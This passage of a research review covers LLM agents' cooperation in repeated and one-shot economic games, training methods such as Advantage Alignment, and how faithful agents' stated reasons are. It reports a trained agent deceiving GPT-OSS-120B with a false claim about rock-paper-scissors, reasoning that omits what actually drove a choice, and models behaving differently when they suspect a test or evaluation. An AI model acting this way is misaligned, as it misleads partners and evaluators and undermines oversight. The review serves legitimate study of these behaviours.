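All four ordinary models contributed more than any of the reasoning models. But o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort increased, so the results don't show that more reasoning always means less cooperation. The figures for high-effort o3-mini and for o1-preview each come from a single run. High-effort o3-mini agents earned less than they would have if nobody had contributed, probably because they spent so many tokens on punishment.

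The researchers deliberately gave the agents no goal. Even so, o1-mini's stated reason for contributing nothing was that it "allows me to maximize my own payoff". The model seems to have adopted the standard textbook goal for such a problem and then solved for it correctly. Reasoning can help an agent find the best way to reach a goal, but something else has to determine whose payoffs the agent tries to maximize.

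### Later models defect without reasoning too

By 2026, the difference between reasoning models and ordinary models had largely disappeared in single-round games. Tewolde and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning switched off and Qwen3-30B, an ordinary model, defected about as consistently as the reasoning models did. Qwen3-30B is the weaker example, because the researchers asked every model except the non-reasoning Gemini to reason in writing before it chose.

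With a lasting partner, the version of Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning got 65% of the possible gain from full cooperation and the version with reasoning got 63%, so reasoning before each choice made little difference. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that developers now train all their models on text written by earlier reasoning models. If so, a model could have learned the conclusions of such reasoning and no longer need to write it out.

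The instruction to maximise one's own points could also explain much of the change since 2025. Even GPT-4o cooperated far less in Tewolde and colleagues' single-round games, where it was given that instruction and reasoned in writing, than it had in Li and Shirado's.

Cooperation also depends on the type of game. Llama 3.3 70B contributed the most in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' public goods game. In the morally charged prisoner's dilemmas of *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), it cooperated as little as the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated more. The label "reasoning model" is a poor guide for choosing a cooperative agent.

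Newer reasoning models do not seem generally selfish in repeated games. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against programs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated 91% of the time with a generous program that rewarded cooperation and forgave some defections. They cooperated only 18% of the time with an extortionate program that exploited its partner and cooperated just enough to encourage further cooperation. In the harmony game, these three models cooperated every time, while Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated about 60% of the time.

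The older models lost points by defecting in the harmony game, which suggests that the newer models understand the payoffs better. Reasoning at the moment of choice may not be the reason, because the newer models still beat the older ones at harmony when the researchers reduced how much they could think, and the two generations differ in many other ways. Reasoning also didn't lead the newer models to play the last round the same way. With a generous partner, GPT-5.2 always defected in round 20, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated.

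A model that answers without reasoning can also be erratic. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 4 Scout cooperated in nearly every round of one dilemma, regardless of how much history it was given. In another dilemma, it cooperated 99% of the time with a history of three rounds, 0% with five and 5% with ten. The theory of repeated games would not predict such jumps, and a partner could hardly learn what to expect from this agent.

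### Training agents to cooperate without being exploited

None of the three usual training stages trains a model to deal with the same partner over time. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested adding such training. They first used ordinary reinforcement learning, in which copies of a model play each other and each learns from its own points. Every model they tried, from several developers, learned to play greedily in all three games.

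One of the games, Trust-and-Split, resembles a long trading relationship. Two agents divide ten coins in each round. Each coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning rock-paper-scissors hand and 1 point to the other. Each agent sees only its own hand, so they exchange messages before making their claims. If both claim all ten coins, they get five each, for a total of 55 points. If the agent with the losing hand claims nothing, the total is 100. That agent gives up 5 points so that its partner gains 50, and it benefits only if its partner does the same when the hands are reversed. The greedy agents told each other the truth about their hands but still claimed all ten coins.

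Piche and colleagues then used a method called Advantage Alignment. An agent's advantage in a round is how much better it did than in comparable games. Ordinary training reinforces a choice according to the agent's own advantage from then on, *A*ₜ. Advantage Alignment instead uses

*A*ₜ + βγ*B*ₜ(γ*A*ₜ₋₁ + γ²*A*ₜ₋₂ + …),

where *B*ₜ is the partner's advantage, γ reduces the weight of older rounds, and β sets the strength of the added term. Suppose that β and γ are both 1, and that a generous offer has an advantage of −2 for the agent and +3 for its partner. If the agent's earlier advantages add up to +4, the offer scores −2 + 3 × 4 = 10, and training encourages it. If they add up to −4, it scores −14, and training discourages it. The agent thus learns to help a partner when the relationship has gone well and to stop when it has gone badly.

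The table shows the average points per round in Trust-and-Split for agents based on Qwen2.5 7B. The cooperators were trained to maximise the two players' combined points.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator with cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator with greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
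| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The Advantage Alignment agents got most of the benefit of cooperating with each other and lost little to greedy partners. They also exploited cooperators somewhat, as we would expect of a strategic player whose partner doesn't retaliate.

In a harder test, the researchers examined whether a new agent could learn to exploit existing ones. An agent trained against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort learned to claim that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. An agent trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent found no such trick and learned to cooperate, because cooperating earned it more.

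The method is not yet reliable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3 7B, ended in malformed output. The researchers also trained separate agents for each game, so we don't know whether an agent that learned to share coins would negotiate delivery dates fairly.

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) tested this kind of transfer. They trained Google's small Gemma 2 2B model on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with neutral labels, against either tit-for-tat or another copy learning at the same time. They rewarded one version with its own points and another with the two players' combined points. A third received a penalty of 3 whenever it defected against a partner that had just cooperated.

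The version that learned from its own points learned to defect, even against tit-for-tat. This was a poor strategy for a repeated game, because with these payoffs, always defecting against tit-for-tat earns 8 points over five rounds, while always cooperating earns 15. The reward for each choice counted only that round's points, which may be why the agent never learned that cooperating would earn it more in later rounds.

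The version with the penalty almost never defected against a cooperator, and this carried over to four other games with new labels. The version that learned from combined points cooperated everywhere, even in a game where this lowered the combined total, so it had learned a habit of cooperating rather than the aim of raising that total. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the original two labels, the trained models' behaviour changed, which suggests that some of what they had learned was tied to the labels themselves.

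*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games were too similar to the training game to prove that the lesson generalised. *Pedagogical Games* reports broader transfer. After training on purely numerical games with moral rewards, a model took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive settings. This happened only when the training used repeated public goods games, not two-player reciprocity games like those Tennant and colleagues used.

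### Can we trust the reasons that agents give?

Agents in these experiments often explain their choices, and the explanations usually match what they do. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the agents' reasons. Groups whose contributions grew argued for cooperation 63 percentage points more often than groups whose contributions collapsed. But a model that chose first and then wrote a suitable reason would produce the same match. "Reputation" is a natural word to use about any repeated interaction, and GPT-4 wrote about a long-term relationship with a friend even in a one-round game.

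A better test is to remove what the stated reason refers to, such as the audience when the reason is reputation. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, tried this with GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1. In their simulation, each agent earns credits by doing tasks, pays 10 credits per round for upkeep, and shuts down if its balance falls below zero. The agent chooses between packages of tasks that pay different amounts to itself and to another agent. Perrault and Wilder tell the agent either that the other agent won't learn of the decision or that future partners will see the agent's past decisions.

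When its decisions were public, GPT-5.6 Sol put more weight on the other agent's credits and more often gave up tasks it preferred. GLM 5.3 behaved similarly, at least towards agents unlike itself. Claude Fable 5.1 hardly changed. In private it already valued most other agents' credits as highly as its own, and it would let itself be shut down to keep another agent running. Concern for reputation therefore seems to explain part of the first two models' cooperation but little of Claude's, which looks more like unconditional cooperation.

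Perrault and Wilder also checked how much of each change could be seen in the agents' written reasoning. For example, if cooperation rises from 40 to 60 choices in 100 when decisions become public, and 15 of the 20 extra cooperative choices mention reputation or reciprocity, the reasoning accounts for three quarters of the change. For GLM 5.3, most of the change usually came from responses that gave such a reason. For GPT-5.6 Sol, much less of it did, and for some changes almost none. Part of this difference may be because the researchers could read GLM's full reasoning but only summaries for the other two models.

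A model's written reasoning can also omit a reason that clearly affects its behaviour. GLM 5.3 treated a partner differently when the prompt said that the partner spent spare credits on video games, but its full reasoning often didn't connect this detail to how it treated the partner.

Even if an agent's explanation matches its change in behaviour, that doesn't prove the agent weighed its future gains. A model that has learned that people behave better when watched could change both its choice and its explanation in response to the sentence about future partners. Researchers could separate these possibilities by keeping decisions public while making future encounters much less likely. Zhu and colleagues' gossip experiment came close to this, since its reasoning models responded both to public messages and to the value of future rounds, although the prompts gave them more guidance.

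The agents may also be responding to whoever is evaluating them. GLM 5.3 mentioned that it might be in a test or simulation in 19% of the sampled responses when its decisions were private and 27% when they were public. In another condition, Perrault and Wilder told the models that this was an evaluation and that their score would be the average number of credits earned. GPT-5.6 Sol became much less cooperative, although only 4 of its 400 sampled responses across all conditions mentioned a test.
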